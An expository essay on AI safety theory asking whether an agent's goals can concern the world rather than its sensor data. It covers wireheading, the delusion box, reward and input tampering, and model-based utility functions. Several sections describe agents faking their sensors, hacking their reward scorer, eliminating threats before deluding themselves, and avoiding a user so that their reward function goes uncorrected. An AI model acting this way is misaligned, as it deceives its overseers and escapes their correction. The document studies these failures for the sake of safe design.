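# Can a Machine Have Goals About the World Itself, or Only About What It Observes?

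## The question: how a goal computed from sensors could be about anything else

An artificial agent is a machine that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions to bring about some result. People usually describe that result as a fact about the world, such as a floor being clean or a patient recovering. The machine has no direct access to such facts and can only infer them from the numbers it receives from its sensors. AI safety researchers disagree about whether such a machine can have a goal about the floor itself, or only about the numbers.

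Suppose engineers build a machine to keep a diamond in a room. It sees the room through one camera, and it can lock the door and move a robotic arm. Normally, the diamond is in the room whenever the camera shows it there. But if someone, possibly the machine, taped a photograph of the diamond over the lens, the camera would show the diamond even if it were gone. A *world-state goal* depends on how things are outside the machine, so the machine succeeds only if the diamond is really there, whether or not it ever detects this. An *observation-based goal* depends on what the sensors report, whatever caused the report, so the photograph would satisfy it as well as the diamond would. The engineers had a world-state goal in mind, but it is less clear that a camera, some memory and a processor could have one.

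### The parts of an agent

*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, sets out the usual formal picture. At each time step $t$ the world is in some state $z_t$, which for the diamond machine includes where the diamond is, where the camera points and everything else about the world. The machine sees only an observation $x_t$, here a camera image, which is a "noisy and lossy function" of the state. It then takes an action $a_t$, and the world moves to a new state that depends on the old state, the action and chance. The history $h_t = (x_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, x_t)$ is the full record of what the machine has observed and done. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action from the history.

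The machine also has a world model, which describes which states produce which observations and how its actions change things. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) explains that because the true state is hidden, competent behavior requires an internal belief about it and a way to update that belief as observations arrive. The diamond's position is a latent variable in such a model, meaning that the machine infers it but never observes it. The model can be wrong. Levine imagines a delivery drone that sets the pizza down in traffic because its map mislabels a highway as the customer's address.

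The last component is the utility function, which assigns a number to each way things could go; the agent picks the policy with the highest expected number. What this function takes as input matters a lot. In the version Levine takes from economics, the input is a complete trajectory $\tau = (z_1, x_1, a_1, \ldots, z_N, x_N, a_N)$, including the hidden states, although the policy has only the history to work with. Levine also presents active inference, a framework from theoretical neuroscience in which the goal is a probability distribution $g$ over the observations that the agent would like to receive. In Levine's example, an animal's $g$ is concentrated near its normal body temperature, so a chill counts as a surprise and the animal acts to get warm again. One can translate this goal into a utility, $u(\tau) = \sum_t \log g(x_t)$, which depends only on observations.

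So both kinds of goal can be expressed mathematically, including goals defined as functions of hidden states. The doubt is whether a physical machine, which computes its actions from its history, can have such a goal.

### The collapse claim

The collapse claim is that every world-state goal in a physical machine is really an observation-based goal. It goes like this:

1. An agent has only its history to go on: what its sensors have reported and what it has done.
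2. Anything the agent computes, given its program, is a function of that history.
3. So its goal, insofar as the goal guides its actions, is a function of that history.
4. So its goal is about observations and not about the world.

The last step is disputed, but the earlier ones are hard to deny. The Alignment Forum essay *0th person and 1st person logic* points out that everything an agent learns about the world comes through its sensors, and that no law guarantees a given reading fits only one situation.

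Step 3 even has an exact form. Take any utility $u(\tau)$ that depends on hidden states, and define a new one by averaging over the hidden states that the complete history leaves open, weighted by the probabilities in the world model:

$$\bar u(h_N, a_N) = \mathbb{E}\left[u(\tau) \mid h_N, a_N\right].$$

Averaging these averages gives the overall average, so $\mathbb{E}[u(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}[\bar u(h_N, a_N)]$ under every policy. An agent that maximizes $\bar u$ therefore ranks policies exactly as an agent that maximizes $u$ does, and an observer could not tell the two apart by their actions, even though $\bar u$ contains no hidden variables.

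This looks like a proof of the collapse claim, but a small example shows what is missing. Let $u$ be 1 if the diamond is in the room at the end and 0 otherwise. Say the world model gives a 99% chance that the diamond is there when an untouched camera shows it, and a 50% chance when the machine has taped a photograph over the lens, since the image then carries no information. Then $\bar u$ is 0.99 for the honest history and 0.5 for the faked one, although the final image is the same in both. A goal that asked only for that image would score them equally. So $\bar u$ is a function of the history, as step 3 requires, and yet it marks down images that the machine faked, because the history includes the machine's own actions and the world model includes what tape does to a lens. Being a function of the history is a much weaker property than being indifferent to what caused the image, and step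 4 needs the stronger one. (Bill Hibbard's formal agents, whose utility function applies to a learned model, turn this reply into a design.)

The claim still has defenders. In a comment under *Locality of goals*, another forum essay, one reader argued that there "aren't actually any 'environment' goals", because calling a goal environment-based is shorthand for saying that it depends on the agent's input, internal state and output together. The reader concluded that people are like complex thermostats, and that we should expect self-deception by default. This argument is compatible with the example above, since $\bar u$ also depends on inputs and outputs. It mostly gives world-state goals a different name, and the practical warning about self-deception still applies.

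Wanting a square on a grid to be red and wanting to believe that it is red are different goals, although other commenters, replacing observation with belief, say a robot can only have the second. A plan to corrupt the robot's own memory would score very well on future belief and badly on $u$, so a planner with a decent model of itself would act differently on the two goals.

Theorists treat the distinction between goals about the world and goals about observations as real. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) proves that one can recover an approximation of an agent's environment from its policy if the policy is capable enough. The proof defines the agent's goals in terms of real states, although the agent sees only observations, and it leaves open what would follow for an agent that is good only at "observation-phrased" goals. The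 proof is weak evidence about physical machines because the mathematician specifies the goals from outside the agent.

### A defense of the claim that its author withdrew

One forum post went further than the collapse claim. It argued that a reinforcement learner, which is trained with a numerical reward for good behavior, optimizes the output of its goal function, a single number $G$, and not the sensor data or the physical events behind the data. On this view, if a plan raises $G$ by breaking its connection to the inputs, the learner will take that plan. The author expected an advanced learner to break into its own servers, replace its goal function with the largest number the computer can store, and then do nothing more. Raising one's own measure of success directly, without bringing about the thing it measures, is called wireheading.

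The author later added a note disagreeing with most of the post because of Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner argues that reward shapes how an agent makes decisions and does not automatically become what the agent wants. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. At those moments the robot's network is processing information about trash and cans, so the reward strengthens its trash-handling. Even if the robot later works out what the button does, training has never strengthened any decision aimed at the button, so Turner sees no reason for the robot to seize it.

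Which algorithms produce reward-seekers is still disputed. The withdrawn post had tried to settle that question for all algorithms by definition. Turner makes an exception for AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a reward maximizer, and a 2023 note restricts the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without a model of the environment. The question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, posted on the same forum, cites a reply to Turner in which the writer Gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

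### Three questions in one

Much of this argument runs together three questions that can have different answers.

*What does the agent compute its goal from?* From its history, always. On this the collapse claim is right.

*What is the goal about?* This asks which thing in the world, if any, has to be a certain way for the goal to be met. A weather service computes the chance of rain tomorrow entirely from readings it took today, and the forecast is still about tomorrow. What someone computes a quantity from does not fix what the quantity is about. (It doesn't follow that the diamond variable in a machine's model succeeds in being about the diamond. Something has to make it so, and philosophers disagree about what.)

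*What would the agent do if it could fake the evidence?* Engineers care most about this question, which concerns behavior. Knowing what the goal is about isn't enough to answer it. A machine with a goal about the state of the world might cover the lens because its model fails to predict that this hides the diamond, while a machine with a goal about its observations might never consider tampering.

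### Four types of goal

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, an essay on the same group of forums, sorts goals by what the utility function takes as input. It assumes a sharp boundary between agent and environment, called "Cartesian" after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. Environmental states are outside the boundary, internal states are inside it, observations cross into the agent, and actions cross out of it. An agent can value any of the four. The last column below applies the scheme to the diamond.

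| Type of goal | Examples in the essay | For the diamond machine |
|---|---|---|
| Environment-based (a world-state goal) | A machine that maximizes the number of paperclips | The diamond is in the room |
| Observation-based | A bot that wants to build itself a perfect virtual reality | The camera shows a diamond |
| Internal-based | A bot that cares only about being happy | The machine's memory contains "diamond present" |
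| Action-based | A bot that just wants to twitch | The machine keeps locking the door, whatever comes of it |

In the essay, the paperclip maximizer sees through one monitor and acts with a keyboard and mouse. Its possible observations are the values that a 1080 × 1920 screen can take. Its utility function is the number of paperclips in the universe and does not include the screen.

*Locality of goals* credits a four-way split of this kind to the researcher Evan Hubinger and adds a rough measure: how far from the system one must look to check whether it has met its goal. For "my sensor reads 23", checking the sensor is enough. "The room stays at 23°C" requires checking the room, and "nobody dies of cancer" requires checking the whole planet.

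### When nothing can tell the types apart

In many simple settings, an observation-based goal and a world-state goal are the same in practice. Let $O(z)$ be the observation that state $z$ produces, and suppose that each observation corresponds to exactly one state. Then $O$ has an inverse, and any utility $u_{env}$ over states has a matching utility over observations, $u_{obs}(x) = u_{env}(O^{-1}(x))$, which gives every outcome the same score. For example, a chess program that reads the whole board cannot change what it reads without changing the position, so no test inside the game could show which of the two goals it has. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* notes that many toy agents have this structure, which is a reason not to draw broad conclusions from them.

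With the photograph, $O$ no longer has an inverse, because "diamond present" and "diamond gone, photograph over the lens" produce the same image. The second state satisfies the goal about the image but not the goal about the diamond. As the same essay points out, though, an agent that does not know it can fool its sensors will act the same way under either goal. Good behavior from a machine that has never thought of tampering is therefore very little evidence about its goal.

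Refusing to tamper doesn't fully settle the matter either. In the essay's example, Alice cares about the world and refuses to enter a perfect simulation. One can still describe Alice as caring only about observations, but intensely disliking the observation of entering the simulation. This description fits everything Alice does, but it is more complicated because it has to assign terrible scores to particular observations. The essay proposes choosing the type of goal that gives the simpler description. Behavior does sometimes rule out a type. If the whole environment is one switch and an optimal agent flips it forever, the agent's goal cannot be purely about the switch's position.

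Simplicity seems a reasonable guide for Alice, but for a thermostat it doesn't distinguish between some of the types. Each sensor reading goes with exactly one internal state, so an observation-based and an internal-based description are equally short. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom *Locality of goals* quotes at length, observed that the same control box could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone wired it up differently, so nothing in the box ties it specifically to heat. Dennett thinks that as a device gains more sensors and richer behavior, fewer alternative hookups would work, until it becomes natural to say that the device has beliefs about this room and its temperature. On that view, being about the world is a matter of degree, and a single camera adds rather little.

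### The agent as part of the world

The discussion so far has relied on a boundary between agent and environment that does not exist. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) illustrate the problem in *Embedded Agency* with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, seeing it only through the screen and affecting it only through the controller. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. An embedded agent like Emmy has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around it.

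The diamond machine's camera is therefore one more object that its arm can reach. The world model, the stored history and the utility function are patterns in memory chips. A full description of the state $z_t$ includes these patterns and the camera, and the machine's actions can change any of them. The machine could cover the lens or feed a recording into the cable, which is called input tampering. The purest example is the "delusion box", an imagined device that lets an agent set its own observations. The machine could also edit the estimate in its memory, or the code that scores the estimate.

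A machine smaller than its environment has fewer possible observations than the environment has states, so some states must share an observation. An embedded agent that cares about the world at large therefore can't have a one-to-one match between states and observations, in which case it would make no difference whether its goal was about the world or about its observations.

Demski and Garrabrant point out that if programmers reward AIXI by pressing a button, AIXI does better by taking control of the button than by working out what the programmers want. Building the button into the agent as a sealed box doesn't help, because an agent that aims at high output from the box has a reason to break into it. Daniel Dewey's observation-utility agent removes this incentive by using the box as it is now to score the predicted outcomes of its plans. A plan to hack the box then scores poorly, because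 the unhacked box evaluates it.

That solves the problem with the button, provided somebody can specify the utility function. If the agent has to learn the function from people, the people become the weak point. Demski and Garrabrant write, "Anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked." They imagine a drug that makes people care only about taking the drug. An agent whose task is to satisfy human preferences could find it easier to do so by giving people the drug.

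## The delusion box: agents whose goal is about what they observe

In their 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau asked what different kinds of idealized agent would do with a "delusion box", which lets them choose their own observations. Their agents resemble AIXI. Each considers every computable environment that fits its history, weights those environments by prior probability, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. Nobody could build such an agent, because it needs unlimited computing power. The idealization helps here, since no agent will leave the box alone merely because it failed to think of using it.

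### Rewriting the next observation

Ring and Orseau divide the world into an inner environment, which contains everything the designers care about, and a delusion box, which stands between the inner environment and the agent. The agent's action at step $t$ is a pair, $a_t = \langle d_t, a^e_t \rangle$. Here $a^e_t$ is an ordinary action, such as moving an arm, and $d_t$ is a computer program. The inner environment produces an observation $o^e_t$, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result:

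$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t).$$

At first the program passes every observation through unchanged. The agent can replace it with a program that always outputs a picture of a diamond, or with one that keeps the picture and alters a single number. The agent does not initially know that its actions have these two parts, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to assign a suitably high probability, $P(DB)$, that a delusion box exists.

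### Four agents and what they do with the box

All four agents choose actions by the same rule. They differ in their utility functions and in how they weight the future.

A reward-seeking agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation and tries to collect as much as it can over a fixed number of steps. The reward passes through the box like everything else, so the agent can set it to 1. Suppose the agent would earn an average of $\bar r$ without the box. Using the box is worth more than $P(DB) \cdot 1$, even if the attempt earns nothing when there is no box. Not using it is worth less than $P(DB) \cdot \bar r + (1 - P(DB)) \cdot 1$, which generously assumes that honest work earns full reward in a world without a box. Comparing the two shows that the agent will use the box once

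$$P(DB) > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

If honest work averages 0.6, the threshold is $1/1.4$, or about 0.71. At a probability of 0.75, the box is worth at least 0.75 and honest work at most $0.75 \times 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.70$. Raising the honest average to 0.9 moves the threshold to about 0.91, and only a perfect average would keep the agent from ever switching to the box. These thresholds are upper limits, because they assume that honest work earns a perfect reward when there is no box. If it earned 0.6 whether or not a box existed, the agent would switch at a probability of 0.6.

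The goal-seeking agent has a task to complete, but its utility depends only on whether its observations pass some test, and each step of delay halves the value of passing. Suppose the shortest passing sequence of observations takes $n$ steps to fake and the honest route takes $l$ steps. The agent then prefers the delusion box if $P(DB)$, the probability it assigns to the box existing, is greater than $2^{n-l}$. If faking takes two steps and honest work takes ten, the threshold is $2^{-8}$, about 0.4%, so the agent could choose the box even if it thought the box almost certainly did not exist.

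A prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. In a complicated world, the agent makes many errors before it learns how the world works. It makes fewer errors in learning only that the world contains a delusion box, because all the possible worlds with a box together have more prior probability than the one true world. Once the agent believes the box exists, it programs the box to output something predictable, such as an endless row of zeros.

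Only the knowledge-seeking agent resists the delusion box. It tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can, so its utility is $u(h) = -\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total prior probability of the environments that still fit its history. Output from its own program can't help it tell one world with a box from another, so to learn more it needs the inner environment's real output. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent will not *consistently* use the box, though it may occasionally experiment with it. Their argument covers a version that already knows the true environment, and they expect a learning version to behave similarly.

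Every utility function in the paper takes only the history as input, so the knowledge-seeker is another case in which the cause of the observations can matter even when utility depends only on the history. An agent is vulnerable when it can produce a high-scoring sequence of observations by itself, and the knowledge-seeker can't. Its goal still isn't the kind of world-state goal the diamond's owners had in mind, because it would want to find out where the diamond was but wouldn't mind losing it.

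Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" supported by "arguments" rather than theorems with proofs. Bill Hibbard made the same point in a reply, *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), and objected that knowledge-seekers are too specialized to be much help with other designs. The result for the reward-seeker hardly needs a proof, since the setup gives the agent control of the number it maximizes. The argument about the prediction-seeker is less rigorous because it depends on a rough count of errors.

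### What a deluded agent does next

According to the withdrawn forum post described earlier, a wireheaded machine would do nothing further. Ring and Orseau reach a different conclusion when they let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code, so that the agent can in effect die.

In their simplified case, the environment can replace the reward-seeker with a "simpleton", a program that always takes the same action and makes the box output 0. The original agent can use the box to get a reward of 1 at every step, so its reward falls below 1 only if the environment has replaced it. An agent that aimed only to keep its own code intact would have the same utility function, so the two behave identically.

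The reward-seeker can also still see threats coming, because it has to overwrite only the reward and can leave the rest of each observation unchanged. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker generally have to replace whole observations, so they can no longer see what is happening around them. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeker might look for safety before it turns on the box, perhaps by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. So a goal that is only about observations can still give an agent strong reasons to act on the world.

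### Using a scorer or predicting one

A reward-seeker forecasts its future reward as it does anything else. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, objected that such an agent can compare futures only by the rewards they contain. The observation-utility agent instead applies its present utility function to the whole predicted history.

The difference is small on paper. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, write $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$ for the reward in state $S_t$ when the reward function has the settings $\Theta_t$. At time $k$, an ordinary reward-seeker and an agent that scores with its present function maximize the expected values of, respectively,

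$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k).$$

The two expressions differ only in a subscript. The one on the left scores each future state with whatever function is running by then, while the one on the right scores them all with the function running now. Only the reward-seeker, on the left, therefore has a reason to hack the scorer.

Abram Demski compares this to the difference between using a word and mentioning it. "Paris is large" uses the word "Paris" to talk about a city, while "'Paris' has five letters" mentions the word itself. A reward-seeker mentions its utility function, because its goal is to maximize "the function in the utility module", whichever function that turns out to be. An observation-utility agent uses the function to judge the future. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski calls the reward-seeker's incentive to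 hack its reward system the "easy problem of wireheading". He contrasts it with the hard problem of pointing an agent at human preferences that nobody can write down as a function.

Solving the easy problem can give an agent a motive to avoid correction. Everitt and colleagues imagine a grid on which an agent moves rocks and diamonds to a goal area. The users want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the function, and special tiles let the agent change it. A standard reward-seeker changes the function to reward both objects, then collects both. An agent that scores outcomes with its current function and foresees how a correction would change its later actions leaves the tiles alone, but it also avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. Without this foresight, the same agent does not avoid the user and ends up gathering diamonds.

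### A sound scorer with faked inputs

Scoring with the present function removes the motive to alter the scorer, but it may leave a motive to deceive it. Suppose that the diamond machine has three plans. If it guards the room, the diamond stays there with probability 0.9. If it spends its time rewriting the scorer to output 1, or taping a photograph over the lens, the diamond stays with probability 0.5. Here is how three versions of the machine would rate these plans:

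| Plan | Predicts the scorer's output | Applies its present scorer to the final image | Applies its present scorer to the whole history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard the room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Rewrite the scorer | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tape up a photograph | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The machine that scores the final image gains nothing by rewriting its scorer, but it gives the photograph a higher score than actually doing the task. Demski describes a system that learns from examples to recognize bridge-building, then plays a video of bridge-building to its own camera. Trainers could label some such videos as failures, but they could not foresee every trick, especially if the rest of the system kept learning after they stopped training the scorer.

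The machine in the last column, whose scorer is $\bar u$ from the previous section, gives the photograph a lower score. Both machines that apply a present scorer are observation-utility agents in Dewey's sense, so you can't tell from that label alone whether an agent would fake its inputs.

### Six places to tamper

An agent can corrupt more than its scorer and sensors. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) starts from AIXI, whose actions can affect only the state of the world, and moves the agent's parts into the world one by one. The agent can then corrupt its reward, its observation, its belief about the world, or the routine that produces any of these three, which makes six routes in all.

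Which routes are worth taking depends on where the reward comes from. If the environment supplies the reward separately from the picture, the agent gains nothing by faking the picture. If the agent computes its reward from the picture, it can gain by tampering with either the picture or the routine that computes the reward. Computing the reward from beliefs removes some of these incentives. A cleaning robot with this design gains nothing by closing its eyes, because that gives it no reason to believe that the dirt has gone. But if the belief is stored in memory that the robot can edit, it could write "clean" there or rewrite the routine that updates the belief.

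Majha and colleagues tested the four routes that involve rewards and observations. They used *AIXIjs* (2017), a simulator that approximates AIXI by sampling possible futures. The agents searched grids of 7 × 7 to 20 × 20 squares for tiles that sometimes dispensed reward. In the simulator's original wireheading demonstration, stepping on a blue tile replaces every later reward with the largest whole number the software handles safely, about $10^{16}$. Majha and colleagues added versions in which the tile rewrote the reward function, replaced the agent's observations with views of gold all around it, or rewrote the routine that produced those observations.

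The agents took all four routes. Some missed the opportunity to wirehead, but those that planned far enough ahead did so consistently. The simulations match the theory's prediction for programs that plan to maximize a given number. But the experimenters supplied both the number and the tile, so the results provide little evidence about which goals a system would acquire through training.

Tampering is also hard to define by behavior alone. Majha and colleagues call an agent vulnerable to wireheading if its policies differ from those of an agent that cannot reach its own parts. They acknowledge that this definition could include an agent that improves its observation routine. For example, a robot that wipes dust off its lens changes how its observations depend on the world, but its owners would presumably want it to do so.

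### Rewards for single observations

In a 2019 forum post, *What You See Isn't Always What You Want*, Alex Turner argued that rewards based on observations can go wrong even when the agent has no way to tamper. He imagines a reward function that takes one camera image and returns the verdict a wise and moral person would reach after long thought. Even this person could not say whether a black image is good or bad without knowing what else was going on. An image of people dying might be real or an expert fake.

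The trouble gets worse when an agent plans ahead. An agent rewarded for blue pixels would, if it could, show itself a solid blue image forever instead of looking for blue objects. A draft newsletter summary in the comments gives a case in which the sensors work perfectly. A designer wants an agent to gather all the blue blocks in a room and rewards it for seeing blue. That might work if the agent can only carry blocks, but not if it also has a brush and blue paint, because it could paint things blue instead. Whether the reward function is good depends on what else the agent can do in that environment.

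Turner claims that some classes of reward function may contain no good ones, which is stronger than saying that good ones are hard to find. For example, Turner says that rewarding AIXI with any weighted sum of its camera's color values leads to disaster, unless the sum is always zero. One exception in the post is an agent that can see the entire state of a deterministic world with finitely many states. For that agent, some reward function on the current state makes only desirable behavior optimal.

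Turner no longer endorses the post, because it treats reward functions as specifying goals, which Turner now considers a misconception about how reward works in training. But Turner phrased the argument as a statement about optimal policies, and as such it still holds. It applies to agents that actually maximize such a reward, as Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker does by definition.

The newsletter summary replied that a reward does not have to depend on a single observation. If it depends on the whole history, a designer can withhold it when the history includes a trip to the paint pot. Turner's post had already exempted methods that grade whole sequences of observations, but warned that grading only the last few would probably not be enough.

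Everitt and colleagues generalize this reply. If some fixed rule for choosing actions reliably does the task, then a history-based reward function can avoid input tampering by rewarding the agent only while the history matches the rule. On one of their grids, such a function would reward a step up, a step to the right and then standing still. They concede that this is impractical, since anyone who knew the rule could program the agent to follow it.

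Dewey used the same trick to show that every possible agent is an observation-utility agent. For any agent, he assigned a utility of 1 to histories in which each action is the one it would have taken, and 0 to all others. An agent that maximizes this utility behaves exactly like the original. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) later generalized AIXI from rewards to a wider class of utilities over histories. The knowledge-seeker, the machine that tapes up a photograph and the machine that guards the diamond can all be described as maximizing a function of their histories, so we learn almost nothing about what an agent's goal is about from knowing that it fits this description. To build the machine that guards the diamond, designers need a function that assigns high utility to histories in which the diamond is probably still there, without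 listing the right actions in advance. But a history contains only images and motor commands, not the diamond's position.

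## Hibbard's agent: a goal defined on a learned model

An agent can, however, estimate the diamond's position from its history and apply its goal to that estimate. Bill Hibbard proposed this in *Model-based Utility Functions* as a way to stop agents from choosing the delusion box. He got the idea from introspection. He couldn't see his dogs, but he was confident that they were in the kitchen and, since he heard nothing, that they were resting. He cared about their happiness and judged it from his mental picture of the house, not from what he could see. People also choose to see false observations when they watch films, but this does little harm because they use them to update their picture of a make-believe world, not their picture of the real one.

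### Learning a model, then scoring it

Hibbard's agent first spends a training period exploring. It then picks the single program $q$ that best explains its history $h$, weighing how well the program predicts the observations against how long the program is:

$$q_0 = \arg\max_q \; P(h \mid q)\, 2^{-|q|}.$$

Here $|q|$ is the program's length, so each extra bit halves its prior probability. The winning program $q_0$ is the agent's world model. It has internal variables that the agent never observes, and $z$ stands for one complete sequence of values that they could have taken. The designers' utility function scores $h$ and $z$ together, and the agent averages over every $z$ that fits its history:

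$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q_0)\; u_{q_0}(h, z).$$

If the goal is for the diamond to be in the room, this sum is the probability that the diamond is there, given the history. The agent then chooses actions by the same rule as Ring and Orseau's agents.

The designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned anything, so they cannot name a variable in its model. Instead they write a specification, such as a person's name, address and photographs, and software looks for the part of the learned model that matches it. This works only if the designers know something about the environment. In chess they know everything and can program the model in advance, while in a completely unknown environment they cannot write a model-based goal at all. The physical world falls between these cases. Hibbard points out that in a completely unknown environment the designers could not say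 which observations were good either. Relying on a reward signal also requires what he counts as substantial knowledge about the environment, because it assumes that the signal accurately reflects what the agent should be doing.

### A variable that the agent never sees

Hibbard tested the design on a tiny world with three variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$, each either true or false. They change at each step by these rules:

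$$s_t = r_{t-1} \text{ xor } v_{t-1}, \qquad r_t = s_{t-1}, \qquad v_t = r_{t-1}.$$

The "xor" of two variables is true when exactly one of them is true. With probability 0.01 at each step, $s$ takes the opposite of the value the rule gives. The agent has two sensors, which normally show $s$ and $v$, and it never sees $r$. It also has a switch that, while on, makes the sensors show whatever values the agent picks, so the switch is a delusion box. At each step the agent also makes a guess, which has no effect on the world. The agent's utility is 1 if the guess matches the environment variable that neither sensor shows, and 0 otherwise.

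The agent can discover $r$ from its observations. With the switch off and no noise, the sensor values repeat in a cycle of seven pairs. The pair (true, true) appears twice in the cycle, followed once by (true, false) and once by (false, true), so something besides the two visible variables must determine what comes next. If the agent overwrites its sensors for a few steps and then stops, the sensor values are usually where the cycle would have reached without the interruption, so the cycle must be running outside the sensors. Hibbard used a short program to test 1,458 candidate explanations of the simplest suitable form, and only the true rules reproduced the cycle.

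With the switch off, the agent always knows $r$, because $r$ is the value of $s$ that it saw one step earlier. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, puts the accuracy at 99%, but the equations make it 100%, because the noise affects $s$, and the agent sees $s$ before it has to guess $r$. With the switch on, the agent must work forward from its last real observation, and the noise builds up. Its best guess is right about 96% of the time after seven steps, 72% after 70 steps and 51% after 350, which is close to chance. The agent loses an average of 0.01 points even if it turns the switch on for a single step. It gains nothing in return, because its utility depends on $r$ and not on what the sensors show, so it leaves the switch off. The loss from a single step is small, though, and the agent would flip the switch if it had some other use worth more than 0.01 points.

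Hibbard stresses that this utility function must depend on actions as well as observations. Without a record of the switch, nothing in the model would distinguish a reading of $s$ from a value the agent had made up. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker judges success from its observations alone, so Hibbard's result doesn't contradict theirs.

### The variable behind the sensor

In Hibbard's other example, the goal concerns a variable that the agent can see. A single sensor $o$ shows $s$, and the agent can again overwrite the sensor. This time $s$ keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new random value. The agent scores 1 if its guess from the previous step matches $s$. It can be right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, for an average of $(3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875$. If it overwrites the sensor permanently, its average falls to 0.5.

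If the guess had to match $o$ instead of $s$, the agent could copy its last guess into the sensor and score 1 every time. This goal would give it a reason to fake the reading, whereas the original goal gives it a reason to keep the sensor clear. The two goals can favor different actions only because the agent's model has separate variables for $o$ and $s$. The agent learns to separate them by overwriting $o$ for a step or two and finding that the old value comes back.

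### Limits of the examples

Hibbard acknowledges that these are examples, not a proof about a broad class of agents. They are also rather special because the agent's actions don't affect $s$, $r$ or $v$. Hibbard's agents make forecasts, whereas the diamond machine is supposed to protect something.

The results also depend on the world being random. In a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model could predict everything without observing it, so its goal would give it no reason to keep its sensors clear or to fake their readings. Hibbard answers that our universe is fundamentally random, so agents will always need to observe it.

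A specification can also fail to match anything in the learned model, or match several things at once. In the three-variable world, "the variable that neither sensor shows" would be useless if two variables fit that description. The agent would then fail, or keep exploring for a match. Even a good match may be lost when the model changes. The model itself may also be wrong. Hibbard imagines an agent that mistakes a pistol on a table for a hair dryer and shoots itself while trying to dry its hair.

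### Still a function of the history

A defender of the collapse claim could point out that $u(h)$ takes only the history as input. Hibbard agrees, and proves that a computer can calculate this utility from the history in finite time, given a suitable kind of model. Everitt and colleagues call the design a belief-based reward, because the reward depends on the agent's belief state, its summary of what the history shows about the world. They point out that a belief state cannot contain more information than the history it summarizes. So if designers can capture a task with a belief-based reward, they can also capture it with a history-based one, although it is much more convenient to write a reward for the belief state.

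*Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Kaelbling et al., 1998) gives a simple example of a belief state. A robot is in a row of four squares, and the third is its goal. The other three look identical, and the robot starts by giving each of those three a probability of one third. It then tries to move east, which works 90% of the time and otherwise sends it west. When it does not see the goal, its probabilities for squares 1, 2 and 4 become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second attempt, still without seeing the goal, they become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74.

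To plan, the robot averages the rewards of the squares, weighted by these probabilities. Kaelbling et al. admit that this seems strange, since the robot appears to earn reward "for merely believing that it is in good states." They answer that if the robot's model is correct, its beliefs match the true probabilities, so the average is its true expected reward.

The argument for the collapse claim rests on the same equality, $\mathbb{E}[u] = \mathbb{E}[\bar u]$, and a short derivation shows what it depends on. Let $u(z)$ be a fixed utility that depends only on the hidden state of the world. Choose a plan, and let $P$ be the probabilities that the agent's model assigns to histories and hidden states under that plan. After history $h$, the agent's estimate of its utility is $\sum_z P(z \mid h)\,u(z)$. Before it acts, the average estimate it should expect to end up with is

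$$\sum_h P(h) \sum_z P(z \mid h)\,u(z) \;=\; \sum_h \sum_z P(h, z)\,u(z) \;=\; \sum_z P(z)\,u(z).$$

The first equality holds because $P(h)\,P(z \mid h)$ is the joint probability of $h$ and $z$. The second follows from summing over all histories. The right-hand side is the expected utility of the world's state and does not involve observations. This is the law of total expectation. It applies here only if the agent uses one fixed model throughout, it updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule, and $h$ is what really happened, which requires an intact memory.

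The diamond machine from earlier keeps the diamond with probability 0.9 if it guards the room and 0.5 if it tapes up a photograph. We assume that an untouched camera is perfectly reliable.

| Plan | Final image | Probability of this history | Probability that the diamond is there, given this history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard the room | Diamond | 0.9 | 1 |
| Guard the room | Empty room | 0.1 | 0 |
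| Tape up a photograph | Diamond | 1 | 0.5 |

Under a goal about the image, taping the photograph still scores highest, at 1. A history-based goal that uses the last column gives $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$ for guarding and $1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$ for taping, the same scores as the goal about the diamond. A less accurate camera wouldn't change these scores. If the camera were right only 99% of the time, a picture of the diamond would raise the probability that the diamond is there to about 0.999 and a picture of an empty room would lower it to about 0.083, but the average for guarding would still be 0.9.

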